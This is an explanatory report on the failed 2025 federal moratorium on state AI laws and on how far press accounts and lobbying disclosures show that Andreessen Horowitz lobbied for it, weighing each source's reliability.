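# Reports that Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for the 2025 ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

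## What was the ten-year moratorium, and how did it fail?

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a moratorium on state AI laws to their budget bill. It would have stopped states and localities from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and President Trump signed the rest of the bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, on 4 July. Press reports named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one of the moratorium's leading backers.

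Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm, usually called a16z. It buys stakes in young technology companies, including AI companies, and profits if they grow. A state law that requires AI developers to test a model, disclose how it works or pay for the harm it causes therefore applies to businesses that a16z partly owns, and each state can write a different law.

A federal law preempts state laws when it overrides them on the same subject. Congress does this fairly often, and it normally replaces the state rules with a national one, as it did for food labels in 1990. The moratorium included no national rule. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a newsletter article from the last days of the Senate fight, described preemption without a replacement as something Congress "has never really done before". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of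 the AI developer Anthropic, objected that states would lose the power to act, with no federal policy as a backstop. Even Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who became one of the moratorium's main defenders in the House, had told a conference in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

By May, Obernolte was arguing that Congress had to ban state AI laws before it wrote a federal one. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he told a House hearing the day before the floor vote that state legislatures had grown attached to their own privacy laws and had helped block a federal one. He said they would do the same with AI unless Congress stopped them in time, and that the ban would help small companies more than large ones. Democrats at the hearing replied that states had acted only because Congress had not. Much of the later debate was about whether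 a pause would give Congress room to write a federal law or remove the pressure to write one.

### The House text

The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) put the first version of the moratorium in section 43201 of a draft dated 11 May. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, has the wording after the House's late changes (*One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201*, 2025). The moratorium would have barred states and localities from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment. States could still have passed such laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* pointed out that they would have had little reason to.

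"Automated decision system" was the broadest of the three terms. It covered any computational process, including statistical modelling, that produces a score, classification or recommendation and so materially influences or replaces a human decision. Software that ranks job applicants could easily fit that description. Partly because the term was so broad, estimates of how many laws were at stake differed. The Markup, a news site, cited a Stanford count of 131 AI regulations in 43 states since 2016. The advocacy group Public Citizen, in an analysis that Obsolete cited, expected the moratorium to override more than 200 state laws. Forty state attorneys general warned that these would include laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams.

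The exemptions were meant to answer such fears. One clause covered laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI or to streamline things like permits and zoning. Another covered requirements in general laws, provided that they applied in the same way to comparable products without AI. A third allowed reasonable fees. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that favoured the idea, took this to mean that an ordinary consumer protection law could still apply to an AI product, and Obernolte said much the same. But the House text joined the three conditions with "and". Taken literally, this meant a general law against fraud would have survived only if its main purpose was also to help AI, and no fraud law has that purpose. A court might well have read the clause more generously. The later Senate compromise used "or" instead.

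IAPP reported that, shortly before the floor vote, the ban was changed to apply to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and to no longer apply to provisions carrying a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson said the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would protect enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material.

The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214. It never voted on the moratorium alone, because the Rules Committee defeated an attempt by Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to remove it. Taxes and spending got far more attention than the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she would vote against the bill if the Senate sent it back with the moratorium intact, a serious threat to a bill that had passed by one vote.

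### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, and most bills there need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Reconciliation lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions without a real budgetary purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, the chamber's adviser on procedure, judges which provisions comply. The House text looked weak on this test because its $500 million was for the Commerce Department's own computer systems, and the ban on state enforcement did not depend on that money.

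On 5 June, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on a grant. His text added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. States that wanted a share of the new money had to pause their AI laws. Roll Call (2025) reported that this "drops the 10-year moratorium", and it did drop the flat ban on every state. But the ten-year period stayed, according to both the Senate Commerce Committee's summary and Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

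For most of June, the two sides disputed how much money a state would risk by refusing the moratorium. BEAD already had $42.45 billion, all of it promised to the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported that Cruz's text would let the Commerce Department take back existing grants from states that regulated AI. Cruz's committee answered, in a press release quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, that the pause was voluntary and bound only states that chose to take some of the new $500 million. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group critical of the provision, still told Axios (2025) on 23 June that it applied to all BEAD funding. By then the text called the moratorium a "temporary pause".

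How freely states could refuse the pause depended on which funds they would lose. Most could do without a share of $500 million, but losing existing BEAD grants would have been much harder, especially for small rural states. Obsolete calculated that Montana's grant equaled 22 percent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 percent for New York, which was due a similar sum.

On 21 June the parliamentarian ruled that Cruz's version complied with the Byrd Rule. Many people in Washington, including Vice President JD Vance and the Republican senator John Cornyn, had expected the opposite. Five days later she reopened the question, and the drafters revised the text again. Under the new text, a state risked its existing grant only if it took some of the new money. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the provision, accepted that this fixed nearly all of the problem.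 But under the version that Cruz brought to the floor on 1 July, the Commerce Department could cancel BEAD grants to a state that accepted new funds and then broke the terms, and the clause did not limit the loss to the new funds.

### The five-year compromise

The parliamentarian's approval meant the moratorium needed only a simple majority, but that majority was in doubt. If all 47 Democrats and allied independents voted to remove it, only four Republicans would need to join them. Obsolete counted five who might: Marsha Blackburn, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley had reportedly signed a letter asking for the moratorium's removal, and Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had voiced concerns.

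Blackburn mattered most. Her state, Tennessee, had a law protecting artists' voices and images from unauthorised AI copies, and she had said in May that Congress should not call for a moratorium until it had passed its own preemptive federal law. Over the last weekend of June she and Cruz agreed on a replacement, which they filed on 29 June. The text, in the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the pause to five years and kept the link to the new $500 million. It also listed kinds of general law that states could keep enforcing, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

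A law on the list was exempt only if it dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A statute against AI voice clones burdens AI systems by design, so a developer could have argued in court that the statute failed this test. The Institute for Law & AI, whose analysis Obsolete summarised, concluded that the amendment seemed not to protect the laws its drafters wanted to exempt, and it expected a lot of litigation. The compromise also left out the House's exemption for criminal penalties.

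The deal collapsed during the night of 30 June, in a "vote-a-rama", the long series of amendment votes that precedes the passage of a reconciliation bill. The Congressional Record (2025) contains both senators' explanations. Cruz said that President Trump had called the agreement terrific, that it "would have passed easily", and that the other side had backed out a couple of hours earlier. He blamed outside opponents, including China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten. He then withdrew the amendment, so the Senate never voted on it. Blackburn, who spoke next, said that the language had problems and that she regretted the failure to find a compromise that protected governors, state legislators and attorneys general.

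### What the Senate struck, and how to read 99 to 1

Blackburn and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had another amendment ready. Its entire operative text was "Strike section 40012", the section that held the AI provision. Cruz suggested that the Senate adopt it by voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted, because many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn asked for a roll call instead. Ninety-nine senators, including Cruz, voted to strike the section. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

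The moratorium the Senate struck would have lasted ten years, according to Cantwell's statement on the vote, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it would have restricted only states that drew on the new $500 million. The Markup wrote that senators had already cut the moratorium to five years, but that change was never adopted. The bill on the floor was a substitute text, which the Congressional Record (2025) for 28 June lists as amendment 2360. Blackburn and Cruz filed their five-year version a day later as a change to that text. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), a log of the amendment's history, shows that it was withdrawn on 1 July, which left section 40012 as it had been before the compromise. The House's ban on all fifty states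 never came to a separate vote in either chamber.

The 99-1 vote overstated the Senate's opposition to preemption. By the time of the vote, Cruz, the provision's author, had given it up and recommended the motion to remove it. A Republican who liked the idea had nothing to gain by voting no, and would have gone on record as trying to stop states from protecting children and musicians. Cruz's own vote proves that the 99 included supporters, but the roll call doesn't show how many others there were. If Cruz was right that the five-year deal would have passed easily, at least half of the Senate was ready to accept a form of moratorium a few hours earlier, but he had every reason to say so and nobody tested it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) noted that the lopsided result came despite wide support for the pause among Republican allies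 in Silicon Valley and from the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks.

Even some senators who genuinely opposed the moratorium were not against preemption. In May, Blackburn objected to imposing a moratorium before passing a federal law. Cantwell said after the vote that it would allow Congress to work on a national framework. Opposition outside the Senate is better evidence of how unpopular this particular provision was. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, listed 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all fifty states among the provision's opponents.

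The Senate passed the rest of the bill later on 1 July, with Vance breaking a 50–50 tie, and the House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House committee where the moratorium began, promised to keep working for preemption. By 17 November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt, this time through the annual defence bill, according to a later report by the Center for American Progress.

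## What did the reports say Andreessen Horowitz did?

In March 2025, two months before the moratorium appeared in Congress, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) asked the federal government to override some state AI laws. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had invited suggestions earlier that year for an AI Action Plan, which would set out the Trump administration's policy, and the firm made the request in its submission. Obsolete quoted the firm's request for a federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development". Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) summarised the submission for the public in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* without using the word "preempt". They wrote that the federal government "must lead in promoting and regulating a national AI market", and that states should police harmful conduct within their borders.

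Collin McCune runs government affairs at a16z, and Matt Perault runs AI policy. Perault had been making the same case in interviews since the start of February. Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) quoted him warning that America could not compete under "a state-by-state patchwork". He made a similar argument on a POLITICO podcast, *How should states regulate AI?*, whose producers said a16z wanted the federal government to preempt states on the development of AI. The firm had therefore publicly supported some kind of preemption well before May. It is less clear how closely the moratorium matched what the firm had asked for.

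### The request and the House text

The firm favored regulating the use of AI but not its development. Under this policy, a government would punish a company that used AI to defraud customers or discriminate against job applicants, but it would not tell developers how to build or test a model. In the submission, the firm asked Congress to override state laws on AI development.

The House text covered much more than the firm's request, because it applied to AI systems and automated decision systems as well as models. Both covered state laws requiring developers to test their most powerful models. The House text would probably also have blocked a state law requiring employers to tell applicants that software had scored them. That law regulates how AI is used, and the sentence that Obsolete quoted contained no request to block such laws.

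The firm's other statements narrow the gap. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, a post of 4 February, Perault (2025) wanted Congress to take charge of laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of models. He also wanted it to take the lead on liability for content and intellectual property in AI products, which might well have covered Tennessee's law against voice clones. He would have let states keep their existing laws on consumer protection, crime, civil rights and antitrust. The moratorium's supporters thought its exemption for general laws would do much the same.

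Colorado had passed a law requiring companies to decide whether they use AI in a high-risk way and, if so, to assess their systems for problems such as bias. Under the firm's distinction, that is mostly a law about use, but Perault still objected to it because a startup without a lawyer would struggle to comply. He preferred a rule confirming that using AI to break the state's anti-discrimination law is illegal. The moratorium would have had roughly that effect by blocking the AI law while leaving the anti-discrimination law in place, at least on the reading of the exemptions that Obernolte and the R Street Institute favoured.

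Another difference was that a16z had asked for federal leadership, but the moratorium didn't replace the state rules with a federal one. The firm also opposed burdensome federal requirements on model development, so a ban on state rules alone would have given developers most of what a16z wanted for them, though not the permanent national standard.

### The firm's statements on a moratorium

Perault's February post also contains the firm's earliest known comment on a moratorium. He noted that a bipartisan House task force on AI had discussed pausing state regulation for a set period so that policymakers could gather evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of AI and its regulation. He wrote that this "could have the benefit of establishing a national approach to AI" while the technology was young, and that it would prevent the lasting harm to competition he expected from a patchwork of state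 laws. States could regulate again once the "learning period" ended.

This was three months before the House committee published its text. Perault was plainly favourable to a moratorium, but he credited the idea to the task force, didn't say how many years it should last and didn't mention the budget bill. He presented it as an option to consider, after a much longer argument for dividing the work between Congress and the states.

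McCune discussed the moratorium in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a podcast episode that a16z released on 6 September 2025, two months after the Senate vote. He said people had misread the text as prohibiting all state law for ten years. He said of a ban that broad, "I'm not sure we would necessarily completely agree with that policy stance." He attributed the defeat partly to reconciliation, which had made the vote partisan, so that only one or two Republican senators were needed to block the provision, and partly to "the doomer crowd or the safety crowd", who had worked hard against it. But he thought the main reason was that its supporters, inside and outside the industry, "were just not organized".

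McCune then described what "we" had done since then to be in a better position "next time". This included getting large, medium and small companies to agree on a position, and was part of the reason the firm donated to Leading the Future. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) described Leading the Future as a new network of political action committees that planned to target what it saw as unnecessary regulation.

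McCune's regret that his side was poorly organised makes it hard to believe that a16z had been neutral. He also called the 50-state patchwork the biggest issue that the firm had been fighting "over the last year and a half or so", a period that includes May and June 2025. But he described the supporters as favouring "some level of moratorium or some level of preemption", which could include people who disliked the House version. He did not say that a16z had lobbied for the moratorium, or whom it had approached. He also had a reason in September to keep some distance from the provision, which had just lost by 99 to 1.

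The firm kept arguing for federal control afterwards. It argued in another September post, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, that the Constitution limits what states may do about AI regardless of what Congress decides. In December it published a roadmap for federal AI legislation. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* contrasted the roadmap with the opposition of nearly 300 state lawmakers to any curb on state laws.

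### Groups with ties to a16z

Two organisations connected to the firm openly campaigned for the moratorium in June 2025. One was the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and investors. In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, an undated statement on Cruz's version of the bill, the network urged senators of both parties to back the pause and promised to get advocates in all fifty states to contact them. The network listed six partners below the statement: Andreessen Horowitz, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and four technology companies.

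The network seems to have followed through. On 27 June, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the network was lobbying both the public and members of Congress. Its spokesperson said this meant contacting Senate offices and using targeted emails, calls and texts. The spokesperson had an interest in making the campaign sound large, but little reason to invent it.

The same network also fought state bills. Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported in June that the network was sending New York legislators a memo against the RAISE Act, which would require developers of powerful models to test them and assess their risks. In August, Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) said a16z and Y Combinator were backing a "lobbying blitz" to persuade New York's governor to veto that bill. The moratorium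 would have made such campaigns largely unnecessary.

How much of the network's work counts as a16z's own depends on its role as a partner, which could range from paying for the campaign and choosing its targets to only lending its name. The network called itself the "national voice for Little Tech", and a16z had announced its own policy agenda under the "Little Tech" label in July 2024. That suggests a close relationship, but neither the network's statement nor its spokesperson's comments show who decided to lobby for the moratorium or who paid for the lobbying.

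The other organisation was the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade association for firms like a16z. In a letter of 26 June to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, NVCA (2025) declared its "strong support for the 10-year moratorium on all state and local" AI regulation. This is quite close to the reading that McCune would later call a misinterpretation. Alamalhodaei (2025), in *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*, called the association a16z's "own industry trade group". However, the NVCA wrote on behalf of the country's venture capital investors, and a trade association can take a position that no single member requested.

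a16z was more loosely connected to the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank where Perault was a fellow. The institute's head of AI policy, Neil Chilson, was one of the moratorium's most vocal defenders. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, Perault described the fellowship as a side affiliation he had kept from his academic career. The institute does not disclose its donors, though Chilson told Politico that they included "Silicon Valley and Austin types". None of this shows that a16z funded or influenced the institute's work on the moratorium.

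### Bloomberg's "top priority"

The best-known press claim about the firm comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*, published on 25 June 2025, six days before the Senate vote. It called the ban "a top priority" for big technology companies like Meta and for venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. The reporters had clearly spoken to people on several sides, including lobbyists and Republican senators, and Bloomberg had no obvious stake in the outcome. But the article gave no source for this claim, so a reader cannot tell whether it came from someone at Andreessen Horowitz, a rival's lobbyist or the reporters' general knowledge of the subject.

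Calling something a priority also describes what a company wants rather than what it did, and the article gives no example of a16z asking a lawmaker for anything. The reporters credited "AI titans" with persuading the Trump administration and Republican leaders to put the ban in the bill, but did not identify which ones did the persuading or whom they persuaded. Later in the article, they wrote that companies had "largely deferred to trade associations" in the lobbying fight, and named the Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS. If a16z did the same, most of its influence would have gone through groups like the NVCA.

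The article is much more specific about Marc Andreessen himself. He shared posts supporting the provision on the day it came out, when the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were also promoting it on social media. Two days later, a TechCrunch report, *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*, listed Andreessen among the provision's supporters. The posts show that the firm's co-founder publicly supported this particular provision, though sharing posts is not lobbying in the legal sense.

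### The people Obsolete spoke to

Obsolete's article went further than Bloomberg's and relied on people with more at stake. Jason Van Beek was the only one of them who linked a16z to the effort under his own name. He had worked on Thune's 2004 campaign and then spent two decades as a Senate aide. He called preemption an "industry priority" and said a16z and other technology lobbyists were "certainly pushing" it.

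Van Beek knew the Senate well, but he was not neutral. He was the chief government affairs officer of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that was lobbying against the moratorium. His claim was limited to preemption in general, which he thought had gained momentum when companies sent in their wish lists for the AI Action Plan. There is little reason to doubt him, since a16z had published its own wish list. But he said the attempt to pass preemption through a budget bill caught him off guard, so he was in no position to say who had come up with it.

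The claim that a16z was behind the moratorium comes from an unnamed lobbyist, who called the provision a "fluke" that had not really come from Big Tech but from Andreessen Horowitz. The lobbyist said the large companies all wanted such a ban but feared that asking for it outright would look greedy, and they were making progress by smaller steps. The lobbyist described the venture capitalists as "less experienced", like a younger brother to the large companies, and said they just asked for what they wanted.

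Obsolete did not say whom the lobbyist worked for. The lobbyist is very probably the "tech lobbyist opposed to the moratorium" quoted earlier in the article. An opponent could gain by tying an unpopular provision to one aggressive investor. If the lobbyist also had large technology companies as clients, they had a further motive, because those companies escape most of the blame in this account. The account could still be true, since lobbyists do hear what other lobbyists are asking for, and the description of the large companies' caution is detailed enough to sound like first-hand knowledge. But Obsolete did not explain how the lobbyist knew where the provision had come from.

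A second anonymous source, a political consultant who advised groups opposed to the moratorium, agreed that the moratorium had got further than its backers expected. The consultant named Meta and a16z as the most aggressive opponents of state AI safety rules, but gave a different account of how the provision began, describing it as a coordinated effort by technology companies already facing bills in several states. Obsolete also relayed a Politico report from May in which the industry seemed unsure of its demands: "nobody quite knows what to ask for".

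Andreessen Horowitz did not reply to Obsolete's request for comment, and neither did OpenAI, Meta, Google, Amazon or the trade association TechNet. Obsolete mentioned this straight after summarising what the companies had sent to the White House, so it is not certain that anyone asked the firm about the lobbyist's story, and the firm's silence shouldn't count as confirmation.

### Later accounts, and what is missing

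Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) cited current and former White House and congressional aides who said that a16z was now regularly the "first outside call" for top officials considering a move on AI. The officials called McCune. These aides were better placed than an opposing lobbyist to know, but they were describing the firm's position in February 2026. The firm probably already had some access in May 2025, but that doesn't show how it used it.

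The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of Andreessen, later wrote that Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws followed "months of lobbying" by the firm for a legislative ban. This could mean lobbying for the moratorium, for the second attempt that House Republicans were considering in November, or for both.

Neither Bloomberg's June 2025 article nor Obsolete's identifies a meeting at which someone from a16z asked for the moratorium, or a lawmaker or aide who received such a request. Neither mentions the firm supplying a draft to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither quotes Obernolte, Guthrie or Cruz on the firm's role in the moratorium, though all three could have confirmed or denied it.

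## What do the lobbying disclosures show?

Companies that lobby Congress must file quarterly reports. The reports show that a16z was paying people to lobby Congress on AI before the House published the moratorium. They are much less useful on the moratorium itself, because the law requires little detail and a16z described its AI lobbying in very general terms.

### What a filer has to report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies with their own lobbyists, and lobbying firms that work for clients, to register and then report every quarter. A lobbying firm files separately for each client. On the quarterly form, the filer gives a general issue area, such as taxes or science, and then describes the specific issues in its own words, with bill numbers where practicable. For each area, the filer lists the chambers of Congress and the agencies its lobbyists contacted, and names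 the lobbyists who did the work. The filer reports one total for the whole quarter, a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000.

Filers don't have to say on the form which side they took, how much they spent on each issue or which senators their lobbyists met. In *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier tried to map AI lobbying from these reports and found that filers bundle their issues. A single Microsoft entry covered AI, cloud computing, privacy and government surveillance, without showing which subject took up most of the lobbyists' time. Searching the reports for "preemption" didn't help either, because before mid-2025 nearly all the results were about financial institutions.

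The disclosure forms leave out some attempts to influence lawmakers. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time over three months on lobbying. Few founders of investment firms would meet that test. If Marc Andreessen had phoned a senator about the moratorium, the firm would not have had to name him.

According to the Revolving Door Project, Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida residence, helping with appointments and policy. Alamalhodaei pointed to the same problem at another venture capital firm, Founders Fund, which reports little or no federal lobbying even though people close to it have unusual access to the Pentagon and the White House. McCune is a registered lobbyist, so the cost of his work belongs in a16z's total. But the disclosure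 form has no place to list individual conversations, including the calls from officials that Bloomberg Law described in 2026.

The disclosures also mostly omit campaigns aimed at the public, because an email asking voters to call their senator is not a contact with an official. *Crypto Industry Is Spending More on Lobbying Than Ever* (Moore, 2025) gives the example of Stand With Crypto, a group founded by the crypto exchange Coinbase that runs such campaigns and discloses no federal lobbying expenses.

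### a16z's own reports

The firm files under its legal name, formerly AH Capital Management and now a16z Capital Management. AI was already a subject for its lobbyists before 2025. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)* shows that one of the firm's early registrations listed "Artificial Intelligence legislation".

a16z's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for January to March, which McCune signed on 21 April, has eight entries. Three are about digital assets, two about the annual defence bill, and one each about tax, health care, and science and technology. AI comes at the end of the health care list, and it is the whole of the science entry: "Artificial intelligence issues; open-source artificial intelligence". McCune and three colleagues, Colin Rom, Sydney Paul and Josh Arnold, lobbied both chambers on that entry.

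The report doesn't mention state laws, preemption or a moratorium. This proves little about the moratorium, since McCune signed the report about three weeks before the House committee's draft came out. But the firm had asked the White House for preemption in March, and the report doesn't include that request. The omission was probably proper, because the Act doesn't count a reply to a published request for comments as a lobbying contact. This means a16z could ask the federal government for preemption in writing without disclosing the request in its lobbying reports.

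The firm also tended not to name bills. It wrote "Stablecoin legislation", although senators had introduced a stablecoin bill, the GENIUS Act, in February. The only pending bill it named was the defence bill, which Alamalhodaei found in a16z's reports from the third quarter of 2023 onwards. The entry was therefore not an early sign that House Republicans would consider using the defence bill for preemption in November 2025.

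a16z's most important lobbying report covers April to June 2025, when the moratorium was before Congress. The biggest gap in the evidence is the wording of that report's AI entry. An Axios newsletter (2025) put the firm's spending for the quarter at $790,000 and wrote that its report "includes digital assets and anti-money laundering proposals". The Hill's *technology crypto lobby gains ground* (2025) gave the same figure and said the firm had lobbied on a range of financial issues. Neither quoted anything about AI.

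The description in Axios matches, almost word for word, the first entry on a16z's report for the previous quarter, so the reporters may have copied only the first entry of a much longer form. The absence of AI from that description therefore doesn't show that the firm had stopped lobbying on it. The summary of the firm's lobbying on Congress.wiki, a third-party database, also omits AI. It lists banking, digital assets, money laundering and tax, even though AI had its own entry in the first-quarter report.

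Axios's coverage is weak evidence that a16z's disclosures did not name the budget bill. The same newsletter reported that Anthropic had lobbied on the bill's AI provisions, so the reporters knew the subject was newsworthy and might have mentioned a16z too if they had seen the bill in its disclosures.

The report is public, and its science entry would be stronger evidence than any of the press accounts. If the entry lists H.R. 1, the budget bill, along with the bill's AI provisions, then a16z lobbied on the moratorium in the legal sense, and the firm's public statements would leave little doubt about which side it took. If the entry repeats the general phrase from the first quarter, "artificial intelligence issues", the question stays open, because that phrase could easily include the moratorium. Without the entry's wording, there is no basis for saying whether a16z's disclosures mention the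 moratorium.

### How two opponents filled in the same form

Other organisations did name the bill. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for April to June lists H.R. 1 and its "provisions related to artificial intelligence", and says that the company contacted both chambers, the White House and the Commerce Department. Encode, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safety rules, was more specific. Its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the same quarter lists the bill's provisions on preempting state AI legislation. Another entry, which covers lobbying in the Senate alone, also lists digital infrastructure grants, which fits Cruz's version with its broadband money.

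Both organisations opposed the moratorium, but their forms do not show this. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter to $910,000 in the second, and someone reading only the filings might well have thought the company was one of the moratorium's main backers. If a16z's second-quarter report names the bill, the entry would show that the firm lobbied on the provision, but evidence for its position would still have to come from elsewhere.

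Encode's report also shows that naming the provision was practical, even for a group with two lobbyists that reported $50,000 for the quarter. With its resources, a16z could have been just as specific, though its first-quarter report suggests that it usually wasn't.

### The firms a16z hired

a16z also paid outside lobbyists. BGR Government Affairs' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) took effect on 1 March, ten weeks before the House draft, and gives the subject as "issues related AI and digital assets". It names seven lobbyists. Several of them had backgrounds in financial policy, including a former staff director of the House Financial Services Committee and a former adviser at the federal regulator of commodity markets. That looks more like a team for crypto legislation than for AI, but the registration doesn't divide the work between them.

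Miller Strategies joined soon afterwards. Black (2025), in *Top Five Lobbying Firms Silicon Valley Loves to Hire*, reported that the firm's founder, Jeff Miller, had signed a16z that spring. Miller had helped raise tens of millions of dollars for Trump's 2024 campaign, and his other clients included OpenAI, Oracle and Apple. This means a16z hired two well-connected lobbying firms around the time preemption reached Congress. Congress was also working on stablecoins then, which mattered a great deal to a16z's crypto investments.

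According to the Revolving Door Project, a16z paid BGR $270,000 and Miller Strategies $410,000 from 2023 to 2025. Nearly all of this must date from 2025, since neither firm began before that March. Over the same three years, Mehlman Consulting received $620,000 and Cornerstone Government Affairs $420,000. The project says BGR, Miller and Mehlman worked on AI and digital assets, and Cornerstone on technology, crypto and energy. Congress.wiki's *a16z capital management fka andreessen horowitz* summarises four Cornerstone reports, totalling $320,000, as about blockchain, securities and energy. None of these descriptions mentions preemption or the moratorium, but they are too short to rule out lobbying on either.

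a16z had many AI lobbyists for an investment firm. In *Generative Influence*, a study for Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 42 people who reported lobbying on AI for a16z in 2025. Google had 45, Nvidia had 28, and the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business association, had 91. The count covers the whole year and includes both staff and hired lobbyists. Anyone whose entry mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles was counted, so the 42 could include people who lobbied mostly on other issues, such as stablecoins.

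Lobbying by the American Innovators Network, the a16z-linked coalition that said it was contacting Senate offices in June 2025, is harder to trace. The earliest federal lobbying payment that the Revolving Door Project lists for it is $10,000 to the lobbying firm S-3 Group in the first quarter of 2026, for work on AI preemption. This doesn't establish that the network filed nothing in 2025. If it didn't file, it may still have followed the law, because a group lobbying through its own staff had to register only if it expected to spend more than $16,000 on federal lobbying in a quarter, and the network's emails and texts to the public wouldn't have counted. Registrants must disclose any outside organisation that gives more than $5,000 a quarter and helps to direct the lobbying, so a 2025 registration could show whether a16z, which is named on the network's website, had that role.

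### What the money can and cannot show

Alamalhodaei put a16z's federal lobbying spending at $1.49 million for 2025 as of late August, compared with $1.8 million in all of 2024 and $950,000 in 2023. Axios reported $650,000 for the first quarter of 2025 and $790,000 for the second, a total of $1.44 million. An amended report might explain the $50,000 difference. Congress.wiki lists a filing marked "2A" next to the firm's second-quarter report, and the totals would agree if that filing raised the quarter to $840,000, but this is only a guess.

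By either count, a16z was spending much faster than in 2024. It also spent an unusual amount for a venture capital firm. Alamalhodaei found that Sequoia Capital spent $120,000 and General Catalyst $500,000 over the same period. Even the NVCA spent slightly less than a16z, at $1.40 million. Compared with technology companies, though, a16z was a medium-sized spender. The quarterly figures in the table come from Axios and, apart from Meta's total, are all below $2 million. The last column adds them up.

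| Filer | January–March 2025 | April–June 2025 | Half-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $8.0 million | $5.8 million | $13.8 million |
| Nvidia | $940,000 | $620,000 | $1.56 million |
| a16z | $650,000 | $790,000 | $1.44 million |
| Anthropic | $360,000 | $910,000 | $1.27 million |
| OpenAI (for-profit company) | $560,000 | $620,000 | $1.18 million |

In *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, an analysis for the campaign group Issue One, Minkin (2025) found that eight large technology companies spent more than $36 million on lobbying in the same six months. a16z, which was not one of the eight, spent about 4 percent as much. That percentage depends on which companies are counted. Minkin included ByteDance, which spent $5.4 million while fighting a law that could force it to sell TikTok, but not Amazon, which spent $4.5 million in the second quarter alone.

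These totals don't show how much anyone spent on the moratorium. Meta's spending fell by more than 25% while Congress was considering it, and Anthropic, which opposed it, had by far the steepest rise in the table. Crypto explains a16z's second-quarter increase at least as well as AI does. The Senate passed the GENIUS Act in June, and Trump signed it on 18 July. Moore included a16z's lobbying in a total of $18.4 million for the crypto industry in the first half of 2025, but The Hill left the firm out of its own second-quarter crypto total because a16z had also lobbied on other financial issues.

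Some databases give a sum for each issue, but the filings don't break spending down that way, so these sums are estimates. Congress.wiki splits the amount in each filing evenly across the issues listed. That method assigns about $81,000 to each of a16z's eight entries for the first quarter, including those on AI and tax. The actual amount spent on AI could have been several times higher or close to nothing.

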